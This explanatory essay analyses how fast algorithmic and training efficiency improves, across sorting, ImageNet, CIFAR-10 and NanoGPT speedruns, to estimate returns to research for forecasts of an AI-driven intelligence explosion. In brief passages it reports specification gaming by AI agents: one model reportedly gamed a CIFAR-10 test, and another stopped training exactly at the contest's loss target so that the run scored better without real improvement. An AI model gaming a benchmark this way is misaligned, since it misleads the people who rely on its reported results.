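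The average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. About half of the families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. Progress was fastest in the 1970s, when researchers improved 34% of the existing families, and slowed in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some families may already have been optimal, but don't count how many.

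Liu searched the literature for proven lower bounds on the same 113 families. The best algorithm matched the lower bound in 64% of them. In another 15%, the gap between the two grew more slowly than the size of the input.

The 64% figure is uncertain. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (Rome, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) repeats it, but *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) cites the same line of work for "around half". About 15% of Liu's lower bounds depend on unproved conjectures. Liu also counts many problems as optimal because they probably need exponential time, although a smaller exponent could still save an enormous amount of computation. "Optimal" here also ignores constant factors. Sherry and Thompson count 4n steps in the pseudocode of one sorting method, and that method would be optimal by this definition even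 if someone found a way to sort in n steps.

The data don't settle whether these limits explain all of the slowdown since the 1970s or only part of it. In the 2010s researchers improved only 7% of families. If 64% had nothing left to gain, that is at most 19% of the remainder, still well below the rate in the 1970s, so part of the decline must have another cause, such as harder ideas or less interest. But if the families close to their lower bounds are also finished, the 7% could be as much as a third of those still open, and limits alone could account for the whole decline.

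A family can also reach its limit without slowing down first. The maximum subarray problem asks for the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. The first method, in 1977, took about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Researchers cut this to n² and then to n log n within two years, and in 1982 Joseph Kadane found a method that takes about n. For a list of a million numbers, this is a trillionfold improvement, or 40 doublings, in five years. There has been no further improvement of this kind because any method has to read the whole list, but a trend fitted in 1981 would not have shown that the limit was near.

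Even when an algorithm uses the fewest possible steps, programmers may still have a choice about memory. Rome and colleagues find that in 17% of families the fastest algorithm isn't the one that needs the least memory, and that nearly 80% of families have never had an improvement in how memory use grows with problem size.

Accepting an approximate answer can lower the floor itself. The goal in the travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route through a set of stops. Solving one case with 85,900 stops exactly took 136 years of processor time. Li and colleagues point out that an approximate method can handle up to 100,000 stops in minutes if a route up to 1.5 times the shortest is good enough. But approximation has helped with only about 20% of the 118 problems they surveyed.

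## Image classification: the series behind a much-used estimate of returns

Nobody can prove how much more efficient training a neural network to recognise pictures could become, as mathematicians can for sorting and coding. Yet AI forecasters often rely on an estimate based on progress in this task, an r of about 1.4 for computer vision. The estimate depends on how fast training efficiency doubles. The two main measurements give doubling times of 16 months and nine months, a difference large enough to put r on either side of 1.

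### A fixed target: 16 months

AlexNet set off the current wave of interest in neural networks in 2012 with its results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained later networks, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each one needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. To match that accuracy, a network had to include the correct label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test pictures.

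Training AlexNet took 90 passes through the 1.28 million training images, with 0.77 billion operations to run each image through the network. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed only 4 passes, with 0.39 billion operations per image. The number of passes fell about 22-fold and the operations per image halved, so the compute fell 44-fold. Over seven years, that is a doubling of efficiency about every 16 months.

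GoogLeNet was 4.3 times as efficient as AlexNet by 2014, ShuffleNet 21 times by 2017, and EfficientNet 44 times by 2019. That is roughly one doubling a year until 2014, three quarters of a doubling a year until 2017, and half a doubling a year until 2019. A floor would produce this pattern, but three intervals are very little evidence, and there would be no slowdown if EfficientNet had been twice as efficient.

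The 44-fold figure also depends on details of the training. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 passes, and Hernandez and Brown calculate that stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold. For the later networks, they made the training step size shrink more smoothly, which alone often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold. They did little other tuning, and more could only have increased the gain.

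Hernandez and Brown consider the most serious limitation to be that the series counts progress only after a network first reaches the target. Matching AlexNet with 2011 methods might have taken an enormous amount of compute, and the series leaves out the progress that made this unnecessary. They suggest that such first-time achievements could represent a further 100-fold gain or more.

### A moving frontier: nine months

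Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, didn't fix a target. They collected the accuracy, training compute, amount of training data and date of published ImageNet networks, and fitted a model to all of them at once. In the model, accuracy depends partly on a score that rises by 0.159 each year and by 0.154 each time compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). One year of research is therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by

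e^(0.159/0.154) ≈ 2.8

This corresponds to a doubling about every eight months. Refitting the model to many random resamplings of the data gave an average doubling time of 9 months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months.

Measuring against a fixed target should show slower progress, because as methods improved, each new network that matched AlexNet's accuracy brought the compute closer to the floor, whatever that floor is. Researchers who wanted to publish a record had to aim higher. AlexNet's single best guess was right for about 63% of pictures, and by 2021 the best networks that used no extra training data reached about 87%. The first network to reach a new level of accuracy usually uses far more compute than the floor for that level. A measurement that follows the frontier keeps adding new levels, so the floor for any one of them has little effect.

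Hernandez and Brown's figures for younger tasks fit this account. In machine translation, the compute needed to match an earlier system fell 61-fold in three years. In the board game Go, it fell about eightfold in one year, although a single research group made most of the progress.

One of Erdil and Besiroglu's two explanations for the gap between their result and the earlier one is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, and easy targets make progress look slow. But their own model gives a halving time of 7.7 months for a target of 60% accuracy and 6.7 months for 80%, so an easy target doesn't bring the halving time close to 16 months. At 88% the model gives less than three weeks, which probably means it breaks down there. The model also can't show the effect of a floor, because it doesn't include one. It assumes a constant rate of progress because Erdil and Besiroglu had too little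 data to estimate anything more complicated.

Their other explanation is that Hernandez and Brown ran old networks with modern software libraries, which made the old networks look better. This is less convincing, because a faster library mostly performs the same operations in less time, and Hernandez and Brown counted operations. However, Hernandez and Brown's version of AlexNet probably did start from better initial settings than the original.

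There may not be a real gap to explain. The interval from 4 to 25 months easily includes 16.

### From nine months to an r of 1.4

To get r, Erdil and colleagues also needed the growth of research effort. They measured it by counting unique authors on papers that OpenAlex, a database of research publications, files under both computer vision and deep learning. Dividing the growth in efficiency by the growth in authors gives an r of 1.45.

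This implies that the number of authors grew by about 90% a year, or almost 600-fold if that rate held from 2012 to 2022. Much of that growth probably came from existing vision researchers switching to deep learning, which few of them used in 2012. Counting everyone who worked on computer vision would give slower growth in research and a higher r.

Erdil and colleagues' main estimate uses Bayesian inference, which starts from a range of plausible values and narrows it with data. Their starting range for r put 90% of the probability between 0.03 and 37.5. Adding the single figure of nine months narrowed the range to between 0.82 and 2.42, with a median of 1.44. A median so close to 1.45 is to be expected, because their starting assumptions made steady exponential growth the typical outcome. They acknowledge that this choice matters a good deal.

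The calculation also treats the nine-month doubling time as fixed, so the range for r doesn't include the uncertainty about it. Simple division with a doubling time of 16 months gives an r of about 0.8. With the ends of Erdil and Besiroglu's interval, 4 and 25 months, it gives 3.3 and 0.5.

Epoch AI adds that the vision data measure how efficiently networks train, whereas the argument for a threshold at r = 1 is about how efficiently AI systems that do research run. Forecasters who start from the estimate of 1.4 usually adjust it for differences like this.

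### Chess, SAT solvers, linear programming and reinforcement learning

Erdil and colleagues made the same kind of estimate for three other fields, and a more detailed one for the chess program Stockfish:

| Field | Efficiency growth | r | 90% range | r by simple division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | doubles every 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | doubles every 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
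| SAT solvers | doubles every 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | doubles every 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |
| Chess | 55% a year | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 | 2.4 |

(The range for chess comes from its standard error of 0.15.)

Chess is the only field with enough data to check the simple division, and in chess it gives a value almost three times too high. If the estimate for computer vision were off by the same factor, r would be about 0.5. Nobody can check whether it is, because a single average growth rate is not enough to test the model.

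SAT solvers have the highest r but the weakest data. Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time from a paper that found algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware, and from the traditional two-year doubling of hardware efficiency.

Nobody knows how close these fields are to their floors, for different reasons in each:

- **SAT solvers and linear programming.** A solver has to read the problem, which sets a trivial floor. For hard logical formulas, nobody has proved a floor much above that. Linear programming improved only ninefold in 20 years, which could mean that little room is left, or only that the field is old and its easy ideas are gone.
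- **Reinforcement learning.** Efficiency here means how few attempts a program needs to learn a task. The floor depends on what the program already knows, since one that has learned similar games may need very few attempts.
- **Chess.** Nobody knows the least computation that can produce a given playing strength. There is a limit on strength, because no program can do better than perfect play, but nobody knows how close Stockfish is to it.

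The limit on strength could still bias the estimate for chess. Erdil and colleagues count every 99 points on the Elo rating scale as one doubling of efficiency. Near perfect play, doubling the computing time would add fewer points than that, so a fixed conversion would understate recent progress and make r too low. But slower progress isn't always a sign of a limit. Stockfish's progress had slowed before 2020, when its efficiency jumped after its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.

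### CIFAR-10: the same kind of task pushed further

Hernandez and Brown mostly used existing networks without tuning them. People who compete for speed records on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, instead tune everything for one target, usually training a network to 94% accuracy in the least time on one graphics processor (GPU).

The series began with DAWNBench, a contest that closed in April 2018. Its fastest single-GPU entry took 341 seconds, according to Cambridge Network's *sets new deep learning standard*. David Page then cut the time to 79 seconds on one Nvidia V100. That was less than half the time of the contest's winning entry, which had used eight of the same GPUs, according to Lambda's *ResNet9*. A later project, hlb-CIFAR10, began by reproducing Page's work on the newer A100 and cut its time from 18.1 seconds to under 6.3, according to the software directory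 Ecosyste.ms. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, then roughly halved that time.

| Date | Time to 94% | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | 341 s | single GPU |
| by 2019 | 79 s | V100 |
| before April 2024 | 18.1 s, then 6.3 s | A100 |
| April 2024 | 3.29 s | A100 |
| later | 2.59 s | A100 |
| by 2026 | 1.98 s | A100 |

The last entry comes from the company Hiverge. A LessWrong post, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, describes a test in which three AI models tried to beat that entry. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't, so the testers let them start from the 2.59-second program. According to the post's title, Claude Fable 5 set a new record but also engaged in specification gaming, which means meeting a test's literal requirements while defeating its purpose. Until someone confirms a faster time, 1.98 seconds is the safer figure.

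The CIFAR-10 time fell from 3.29 to 1.98 seconds in about two years, which is less than one doubling in speed. At the pace of the AlexNet series, there would have been about one and a half doublings. But the post also describes CIFAR-10 as a task that people have not "super aggressively" tried to improve, so low effort may explain the slowdown just as well as a floor would.

The amount of arithmetic a program performs sets part of the floor on its running time. The 2.59-second program performs 0.29 quadrillion operations, according to uithub's *cifar10 airbench*. An A100 can perform at most about 312 trillion operations a second at the precision such programs typically use, so the arithmetic alone takes at least 0.93 seconds. The rest of the time is spent moving data through memory, starting operations, and running steps too small to keep the whole chip busy. Better engineering could therefore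 make this program at most 2.8 times as fast. Any further gain would need a method that learns with less arithmetic, or a different chip.

Nobody knows the minimum arithmetic needed to reach a given accuracy, but it depends strongly on the target. Ecosyste.ms' *CIFAR-10 Airbench* lists versions of Jordan's program that need 0.36 quadrillion operations for 94% accuracy, 1.4 quadrillion for 95% and 4.9 quadrillion for 96%, so each additional percentage point multiplies the compute by almost four. Later versions cut the compute by 19% for 94% and by 37% for 96%.

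So the harder target improved faster, with the same project working on both. This would be expected if the easier target is closer to its floor. However, the harder target also uses more than ten times as much compute, and some improvements work better at larger scale.

### Floor or scale

Suppose a floor explains why efficiency in the AlexNet series doubled every 16 months rather than every nine, and that research halved the compute above that floor every nine months. Over seven years, this excess would fall 645-fold. For total compute to fall only 44-fold, EfficientNet's compute must have been about 7% above the floor.

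That is hard to believe, because Hernandez and Brown hardly tuned EfficientNet for this target, and changing the training schedule had made a two- to fourfold difference for many networks. On CIFAR-10, where people did tune for the target, the best version of Jordan's program reaches 96% accuracy with about a tenth of the compute of standard training. If EfficientNet was at even twice the least possible distance from the floor, the floor had only a small effect on the 16-month doubling time.

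Hernandez and Brown also measured progress on a harder target, the accuracy of the 2015 network ResNet-50. They report a doubling time of 17 months, although the tenfold gain in four years that they list implies about 14 months. If the floor had slowed progress on AlexNet's accuracy to almost half its normal speed, progress on the harder target should have been clearly faster.

The other explanation is that some gains appear only at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with language models. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, but most of the other innovations gave about the same gain at every scale, and their combined gain was less than tenfold.

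Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the compute developers used in 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. In logarithmic terms, 88% of that gain comes from two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold. The largest models in their experiments had under 30 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation.

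An effect like this could easily account for the gap in computer vision. The difference between nine and 16 months amounts to a factor of about 15 over seven years. The AlexNet series also used less compute with every improvement, while frontier networks used more. Erdil and Besiroglu mention a miniature vision Transformer that did poorly when limited to the compute of a 1989 network. But nobody has repeated Gundlach and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet. The results for the harder ResNet-50 target also count against this explanation, since it should have improved faster in this case as well.

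The two explanations bias r in opposite directions. If the floor slowed the AlexNet series, nine months is the better figure for tasks that still have a lot of room to improve, and r is about 1.4. If the frontier moved faster because compute kept growing, part of that progress would stop in a software intelligence explosion, where the stock of chips is fixed, and the r of 0.8 from the slower series might be closer to the truth.

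Separating the two explanations would require training the best method from each year with many different amounts of compute and tuning it separately for each accuracy target. If a floor is the only cause, easy and hard targets should improve at the same speed in the early years, and then progress on the easy ones should slow. If gains depend on scale, the easy targets should improve more slowly from the beginning, and a newer method's advantage over an older one should grow with compute even when both are far from any floor. The AlexNet series improved quickly at first, at about a doubling a year, which slightly favours a floor, but that early progress comes from a single network.

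### Doubts about the inputs and outputs

Newer networks are usually also larger, which makes it difficult for a model like Erdil and Besiroglu's to separate better methods from more compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill's (2025) argument that correcting for this could reduce the estimated progress in language models about tenfold. Nobody seems to have made the same correction for vision. If a correction there went in the same direction, the nine-month estimate would lengthen and r would fall.

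The choice of baseline creates another problem when gains depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each piece of text. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs of equal compute grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold. A forecaster could therefore get a high r or an r of zero from the same models, depending on the baseline.

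Using the number of authors as the measure of input leaves out the compute researchers use for experiments. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable AI models has grown about fourfold a year. If compute for experiments grew similarly, some of the progress that the estimate of r attributes to additional authors came from additional compute, and r for researchers alone is lower.

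It isn't certain that the number of authors drives progress, since fast progress may also draw researchers into a field. Erdil and colleagues tested their method on US economic productivity, using 66 yearly observations, and couldn't rule out that the measured research input had no effect. They did find an effect for Stockfish. The test isn't possible for computer vision, which has only one observation.

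## The NanoGPT speedrun: a small language model trained ever faster

The r for computer vision comes from one average growth rate and a count of authors. The data for the NanoGPT speedrun are much better. Contestants publish their code with every record, and METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, has estimated how many hours of work the records took.

Contestants race to train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 AI chips. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, or fragment of text, and a loss of 3.28 is equivalent to guessing among about 27 equally likely tokens. The target comes from Andrej Karpathy's 2024 reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, which took 45 minutes to reach it.

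Ecosyste.ms' *NanoGPT (124M) in 3 minutes* reproduces the rules as of early 2025. Contestants can change almost anything about the network and its training except the stream of text it trains on. Because results vary by chance, they must submit enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target.

| Record | Date | Time | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2024 | 45 min | Karpathy's version |
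| 3 | October 2024 | 24.9 min | Muon, a new method for updating the network's weights |
| 12 | November 2024 | 5.03 min | A faster way to handle long stretches of text |
| 19 | January 2025 | 3.14 min | Lower-precision arithmetic in the output layer |
| 20 | January 2025 | 2.99 min | Several small changes |
| | about October 2025 | 2 min 20 s | |
| 78 | March 2026 | 85.6 s | |
| | by June 2026 | 79.7 s | |
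| | June 2026 | 77.3 s | Changes found by an automated system |

The last entry is a claim by the AI company Recursive. Wang (2026) gives the time as 77.34 seconds, and BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results* as 77.5.

Training is now about 35 times as fast as in May 2024, a gain of 5.1 doublings. The first 3.8 doublings took less than eight months, and the other 1.3 took 17 months. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, after contestants had applied a long list of optimisations. The record has since fallen by more than half, although a logistic curve fitted that summer would probably have had a floor just below three minutes.

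### Where the ideas came from

In April 2026 METR published a classification of the 77 records up to then, made with the help of an AI coding agent. Ideas that contestants imported directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast. Ideas that they adapted substantially from earlier work gave another factor of 3.0, and ideas they invented gave 1.6. (Multiplied together, these give the total speed-up at the time, about 31-fold.)

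Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions. Many of the early gains needed little original thought. Record 12 cut the time by 30%, mostly by switching to a library that the developers of PyTorch, the software the contest uses, had just released. METR rates the ideas that produced about 21-fold of the 31-fold gain as shallow or moderate.

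### How METR estimated the hours

For its second study, in July 2026, METR had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the code changes, discussions and logs behind each record. The model estimated how long one experienced engineer would have needed to reach that record from the previous one, including time spent on failed ideas.

METR also interviewed two contributors who between them had set 25 of the 82 records. They remembered spending about 142 hours in total on six of these records. The AI model's estimates for the six were 37% lower, so METR multiplied all of the model's estimates by 1.58. This gives about 1,650 hours for the whole contest up to April 2026, or $250,000 at $150 an hour.

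METR's plot of training time against cumulative labour bends sharply near record 19, after about $50,000 of work (333 hours). Before the bend, each 1% cut in training time cost about $200, or a little over an hour of work. After it, each 1% cut took about 16 hours, which METR rounds to $2,500. The cost per 1% does not visibly rise as training time falls from three minutes to one and a half.

METR found that imported ideas took about two hours per 1% improvement, and inventions took roughly eight times as long. These rates are close to those before and after the bend, respectively. So the bend probably marks when contestants ran out of easy ideas to borrow, and a floor isn't needed to explain it.

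The contributors each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing, including sponsored time, and one of them said "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." For this reason, METR leaves compute out of the human costs. Growth in experiment compute is therefore less of a concern here than in the vision data.

### How far to trust the hours

METR calls its estimates highly uncertain and expects that they are too low. Several kinds of work are missing from them:

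- The hours don't include the research behind imported ideas, which was probably far more work than importing them.
- One contributor put his background thinking and conversations about the contest at roughly 500 hours over the year. METR doesn't count these either, although they would add 30% to the total.
- People who tried to set a record and never did don't appear anywhere. This may not matter much, since ten of the 38 contributors account for 90% of the speed-up.

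More seriously, the AI model's estimates agree only weakly with what the contributors remember. For record 46, the contributor reported 40 hours of reading and experiments, while the model estimated about seven hours based on a fairly small code change. Because only six records can be compared, the 95% interval for the correction factor runs from 1.07 to 2.62.

This also weakens the finding that each 1% improvement kept taking the same effort. The model's estimates show no trend over time, but random estimates would show none either. METR points out that the estimates vary a good deal between records, which rules out the model just repeating one number but doesn't rule out random variation. The two contributors are better evidence, because both said independently of the model that the effort stayed the same. They explained that ideas became harder to find, but that improvements in their own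 tools and intuitions roughly made up for this.

### From cost per 1% to r

Increasing cumulative research, N, by 1% takes 0.01N hours. If every 16 hours raise efficiency by about 1%, the returns to research are

r = N × 0.01/16 = N/1,600

| Point in the contest | N, in hours | r |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the bend (1% costs 1.3 hours) | 333 | 2.5 |
| Just after the bend (1% costs 16 hours) | 333 | 0.2 |
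| Halfway through the later work | 990 | 0.6 |
| April 2026 | 1,650 | 1.0 |

On these figures, r fell at the bend to a twelfth of its earlier value and then rose fivefold. It rose because doubling cumulative research took 333 more hours at the bend and would take 1,650 more now, and those extra hours produce a larger gain. Each hour of work produced the same percentage gain throughout the rise, so the rise doesn't mean that research became more productive.

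If METR's hours are too low by the same factor everywhere, r doesn't change. Doubling every estimate doubles N, but it also doubles the hours needed for each 1%. The correction factor of 1.58 therefore has no effect on r, despite its wide interval.

The amount of earlier work included in N does matter. If contestants drew on 5,000 hours of earlier research by other people, which is only about two and a half years of one person's time, then r was 3.3 just after the bend and is 4.2 now. If N instead starts at zero at record 19, r is 0.8 now. All these values use the same training times and the same effort per 1%.

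The law of motion gives a way to estimate r without choosing a starting date, because it implies that the cost of a 1% gain is multiplied by 2^β each time efficiency doubles. METR saw no rise in this cost while efficiency roughly doubled, so it puts β near zero. Since r equals λ/β under this law, r would then be practically unlimited.

That can't be taken literally. With λ = 1, r is 3.1 if the effort required rises by 25% over the doubling, 1.7 if it rises by 50%, and exactly 1 if it doubles. The hours are rough enough that METR could easily have missed a 25% increase, and perhaps a 50% one. METR also doubts that the effort required would stay constant over a wider range.

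The two calculations differ because the second one implicitly counts all the work that it would have taken to reach the starting efficiency. With λ = 1, the law implies

r from counted hours = (1/β) × N/(N + N₀)

where N₀ is the work that the count leaves out. If N₀ is large, the counted hours give an r far below 1/β. For a contest that began with decades of published research behind it, N₀ is surely large, so 1.0 is more likely too low than too high as an estimate of the law's r. How much too low depends on a quantity that nobody has measured.

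The difference also affects forecasts. If each 1% reduction keeps taking 16 hours, another 1,650 hours would cut the record from about 80 seconds to about 28. If r instead stays at 0.53, its average since the bend, the same work would cut it only to about 55 seconds.

### What a constant cost says about the floor

The usual test for a floor is to plot log E against log N. For the speedrun, the line is steep, suddenly flattens at record 19, and then steepens again. A floor alone would make the line flatten and stay flat.

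If each 1% cut in the total takes the same work, that also puts a rough limit on how high the floor could be. Suppose removing 1% of the excess over the floor always takes the same work. With a floor of 60 seconds, going from 180 seconds to 90 would then double the work needed to cut the total by 1%, because the excess would shrink from two thirds of the total to one third. With a floor of 20 seconds, that work would increase by only 14%.

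METR would probably have noticed if the cost had doubled, unless contributors' better tools hid the increase, but it probably wouldn't have noticed a 14% rise. The data are therefore some evidence against a floor as high as 60 seconds, but they aren't enough to distinguish a floor of 20 seconds from no floor.

By one measure, training a model to GPT-2's level has become about 700 times as efficient since 2019, and METR takes this as a sign that many improvements remain. But a large past gain is weak evidence about future gains. The simulated task had only one doubling left after a 500-fold gain.

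### Thomas Kwa's reading

Thomas Kwa, first author of a METR paper on how long a task AI systems can complete, read the speedrun much more pessimistically. When the contest had 53 optimisations, he compared performance with two proxies for labour, lines of code and GitHub stars (which users give to projects they like). The improvements had become smaller and took more code, and he concluded that returns were diminishing steeply. He thought a rapid efficiency gain of more than twentyfold was likely only if future AI systems do research exponentially faster than people, though he attached many caveats to this.

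Critics pointed out that lines of code are a poor proxy for labour, and METR's interviews support this. One record was a one-line change that took about five hours of work. For another, a contributor spent about 20 hours looking for the idea and very little time writing code. Stars measure a project's popularity. METR's hours are a better measure of labour than either, though an AI model that estimates effort by reading code has some of the same weakness as line counts.

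Critics also objected to the axes. The law predicts a straight line only when both efficiency and research are on logarithmic scales, and Kwa's plots didn't use a logarithmic scale for labour. If efficiency rises in direct proportion to cumulative research, r is 1 and growth is exponential once AI does the research. On Kwa's axes, the logarithm of efficiency would still flatten in that case. He conceded that he had been imprecise about what the theory requires. He also suggested an r of about 0.75 as the threshold for very fast progress, because progress can stay fast for a while even as it slows.

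Another possible explanation for his curve was a ceiling on efficiency. Kwa replied that the contest couldn't have reached an absolute limit, because two more improvements had appeared in the previous week. The dozens of records set since then support him on that. But they don't rule out a nearby floor, because results keep improving by ever smaller amounts as they approach one.

A small part of AI development might run out of improvements sooner than the whole. Kwa answered that the speedrun isn't such a small part, since the 53 optimisations had touched almost every component of the model and its training, though he accepted that it leaves out larger scale and better data. Some of the gains carry over to larger models. Muon is now used in large models such as Kimi K2, and when the contest's organisers applied their October 2024 methods to a model 12 times as large, that model matched GPT-2's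 largest version at 2.5 times lower cost than Karpathy's. The same methods had cut the small model's training time about 3.5-fold.

Kwa doubted that frontier AI developers could repeat the contest's first 15-fold gain, because the original NanoGPT code was about 300 lines that its author wrote to be readable, not fast. This is a good reason to set the early records aside, but doing so also removes most of the evidence for steeply diminishing returns. The effort needed for a 1% gain rose when the easy early improvements ended and has shown no clear rise since.

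A further reply applied the same kind of calculation to OpenAI since January 2023. It estimated that staff grew 2.3× a year, computing power for experiments 3.7×, and software efficiency 10×. These figures give an r of 2.8 if staff is the only input and 1.8 if compute is. Both are well above 1, but the efficiency figure is the weakest of the three. Epoch AI's 80% interval for training efficiency extends down to 2× a year, which would give r values of 0.8 and 0.5.

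METR's evidence is better than Kwa's for the period after record 19. It doesn't show steeply diminishing returns, but it is too imprecise to determine whether r was above or below 1.

### Better use of the chips, or fewer operations

Contestants can shorten training by making the chips do more of the work they are capable of, or by finding a method that needs less work:

training time = operations / (peak speed of the chips × utilisation)

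Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a program achieves. It can't exceed 100%, so progress from raising it has a known limit. The minimum number of operations needed for training is unknown.

Ecosyste.ms lists enough data to estimate both roughly. Karpathy's version trained on 10 billion tokens in 45 minutes, and the early 2025 version trained on 0.73 billion in three minutes. Training takes about six operations per token for each of the model's 124 million parameters. The eight H100s can perform about 7.9 quadrillion operations a second at 16-bit precision.

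| | Karpathy's version | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 10 billion tokens | 0.73 billion tokens |
| Operations | 7.4 × 10^18 | 5.4 × 10^17 |
| Time | 2,700 s | 180 s |
| Utilisation | 35% | 38% |

The 15-fold gain in speed combines a 13.7-fold reduction in the text needed with only a 1.1-fold increase in the speed of processing it. Muon alone needs about 1.5 times less text than the usual method and adds less than 2% to the time per run.

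These utilisation figures are approximate because the later program dropped an attention layer and did part of its arithmetic at 8-bit precision, for which the chips' peak speed is higher. Some individual gains were also larger than the small net gain. In October 2024, contestants cut the time from 15.2 to 12.0 minutes by spreading Muon's extra work across the chips and installing a newer version of PyTorch. Other changes apparently made each token slower to process, which cancelled most of this improvement.

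If utilisation was 38% in early 2025, better use of the chips could have made that program at most 2.6 times as fast, reducing its time to about 69 seconds. The record is now 77 seconds. Reaching it without cutting operations would have required utilisation of almost 90%, which is unlikely. So at least some of the recent progress must have come from fewer operations, and some room for better hardware use probably remains.

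Utilisation, the share of peak speed that a run achieves, also seems to have changed little in large training runs. For that reason, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* estimates that engineering improvements of this kind have made training only about twice as efficient, in reply to an estimate of up to 20 times. Forecasters who extrapolate training speed should treat such gains separately, since a program at 50% utilisation can at most double its speed this way.

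BestHub reports that Recursive's latest improvement closed 18% of the gap between the record and "the hardware limit", which implies a limit of about 67 seconds. The improvement cut training time by only 3%, so a forecaster who measured progress by the gap to this limit would see six times as much as one who measured it by total time. But a hardware limit applies only to a given set of operations, so a method that needed half as many would lower it.

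The contest's rules also affect the floor. In January 2025 one entrant reached the target in 2.77 minutes, when the record was 2.99, by dividing text into tokens differently. The result doesn't count because the rules fix the tokens. After record 21 the organisers changed which parts of a run they time and banned a slow optimisation step that contestants had been running before the clock started. These changes added almost four seconds to the measured time, which was 2% of the record then, or about 35 hours of work at METR's rate, and would be 5% of the record now.

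### AI agents on optimised and unoptimised code

METR ran its July study mainly to compare AI agents with human contributors. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 each for computing and model use, and had them start from record 78. It then calculated each model's expenditure horizon, the budget at which people would have achieved the same improvement.

Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, achieved no speedup that held up when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 cut training time by about 1%, with an expenditure horizon of $2,300, and Claude Opus 4.8 cut it by about 1.5%, with a horizon of $3,300. These horizons depend heavily on how much people have to spend to make the same progress. If each 1% reduction cost people $10,000 instead of $2,500, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $14,400.

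The agents made most of their progress early and then slowed. The slowdown doesn't show that the task was near its floor, because METR estimates that people had been improving the same code at a steady rate. An agent can run out of the kinds of idea it is able to find while many others remain. In forecasts of AI-driven research, this limit would lower returns much as a floor would, but a better model could remove it.

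Some of the agents' gains depended on the contest's exact target, so they shortened the run without making language models in general cheaper to train. For example, one of Opus 4.8's changes checked the loss repeatedly and stopped training as soon as it reached 3.28. The contest's maintainer would have rejected this change as brittle. He estimated that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up, and 50% of GPT-5.5's, was good enough to accept.

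Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran newer models on a related contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. The starting program needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 3,010 steps after one day and 2,726 after almost nine days. Prime Intellect describes this as closing 82% of the gap to the human record, but it is a 17% reduction in steps from the starting program. Neither figure shows how much room remains, because the human record isn't a floor.

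Anthropic evaluates its models on a similar task, in which they have to speed up code that trains a small language model on ordinary processors. Its models achieved a speed-up of about 3× in May 2025 and about 52× in April 2026. The second figure is 5.7 doublings, more than the speedrun's contributors achieved in two years.

However, such a multiplier depends on how slow the starting code is. If Anthropic had started with code that took ten times as long to run because of easily fixed inefficiencies, the same final program would have scored 520×. If it had started with code as optimised as record 78, the score might have been barely above 1×, as it was for the models METR tested.

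The comparison between 3× and 52× is still informative, since both models presumably started from the same code and the later one made it run about 17 times as fast as the earlier one. But the highest possible score is the starting time divided by the floor, and nobody knows the floor. If next year's model scores 60×, it could be only slightly better at this work than the model that scored 52×, or it could be far better but have almost no room left to speed up the code.

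## Running a model at a fixed score: how small and cheap it can get

The speedrun measures the cost of training a model once. Developers also pay every time the finished model answers a question, which researchers call inference. Processing one token takes about two operations for each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so

compute per answer ≈ 2 × parameters in use × tokens read and written

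A developer can make answers cheaper by using a smaller model, a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, or fewer tokens. Customers care about this, and so do forecasters, because *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes inference efficiency one of two conditions for a software intelligence explosion.

### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measure how small a model can be for its score. They define capability density as

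density = parameters a reference model would need for that score / parameters the model has

A model's density is the size of the reference model that would match its score, divided by its own size. A model with 4 billion parameters that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. To estimate the reference size, the researchers trained six small models, with 5 million to 830 million parameters, and fitted a curve for how the loss on test answers falls with size. Most models this small score no better than chance, so the researchers used larger models to fit a second, S-shaped curve from loss to score. Reading the two curves backwards, from score to loss to size, converts any score into a size.

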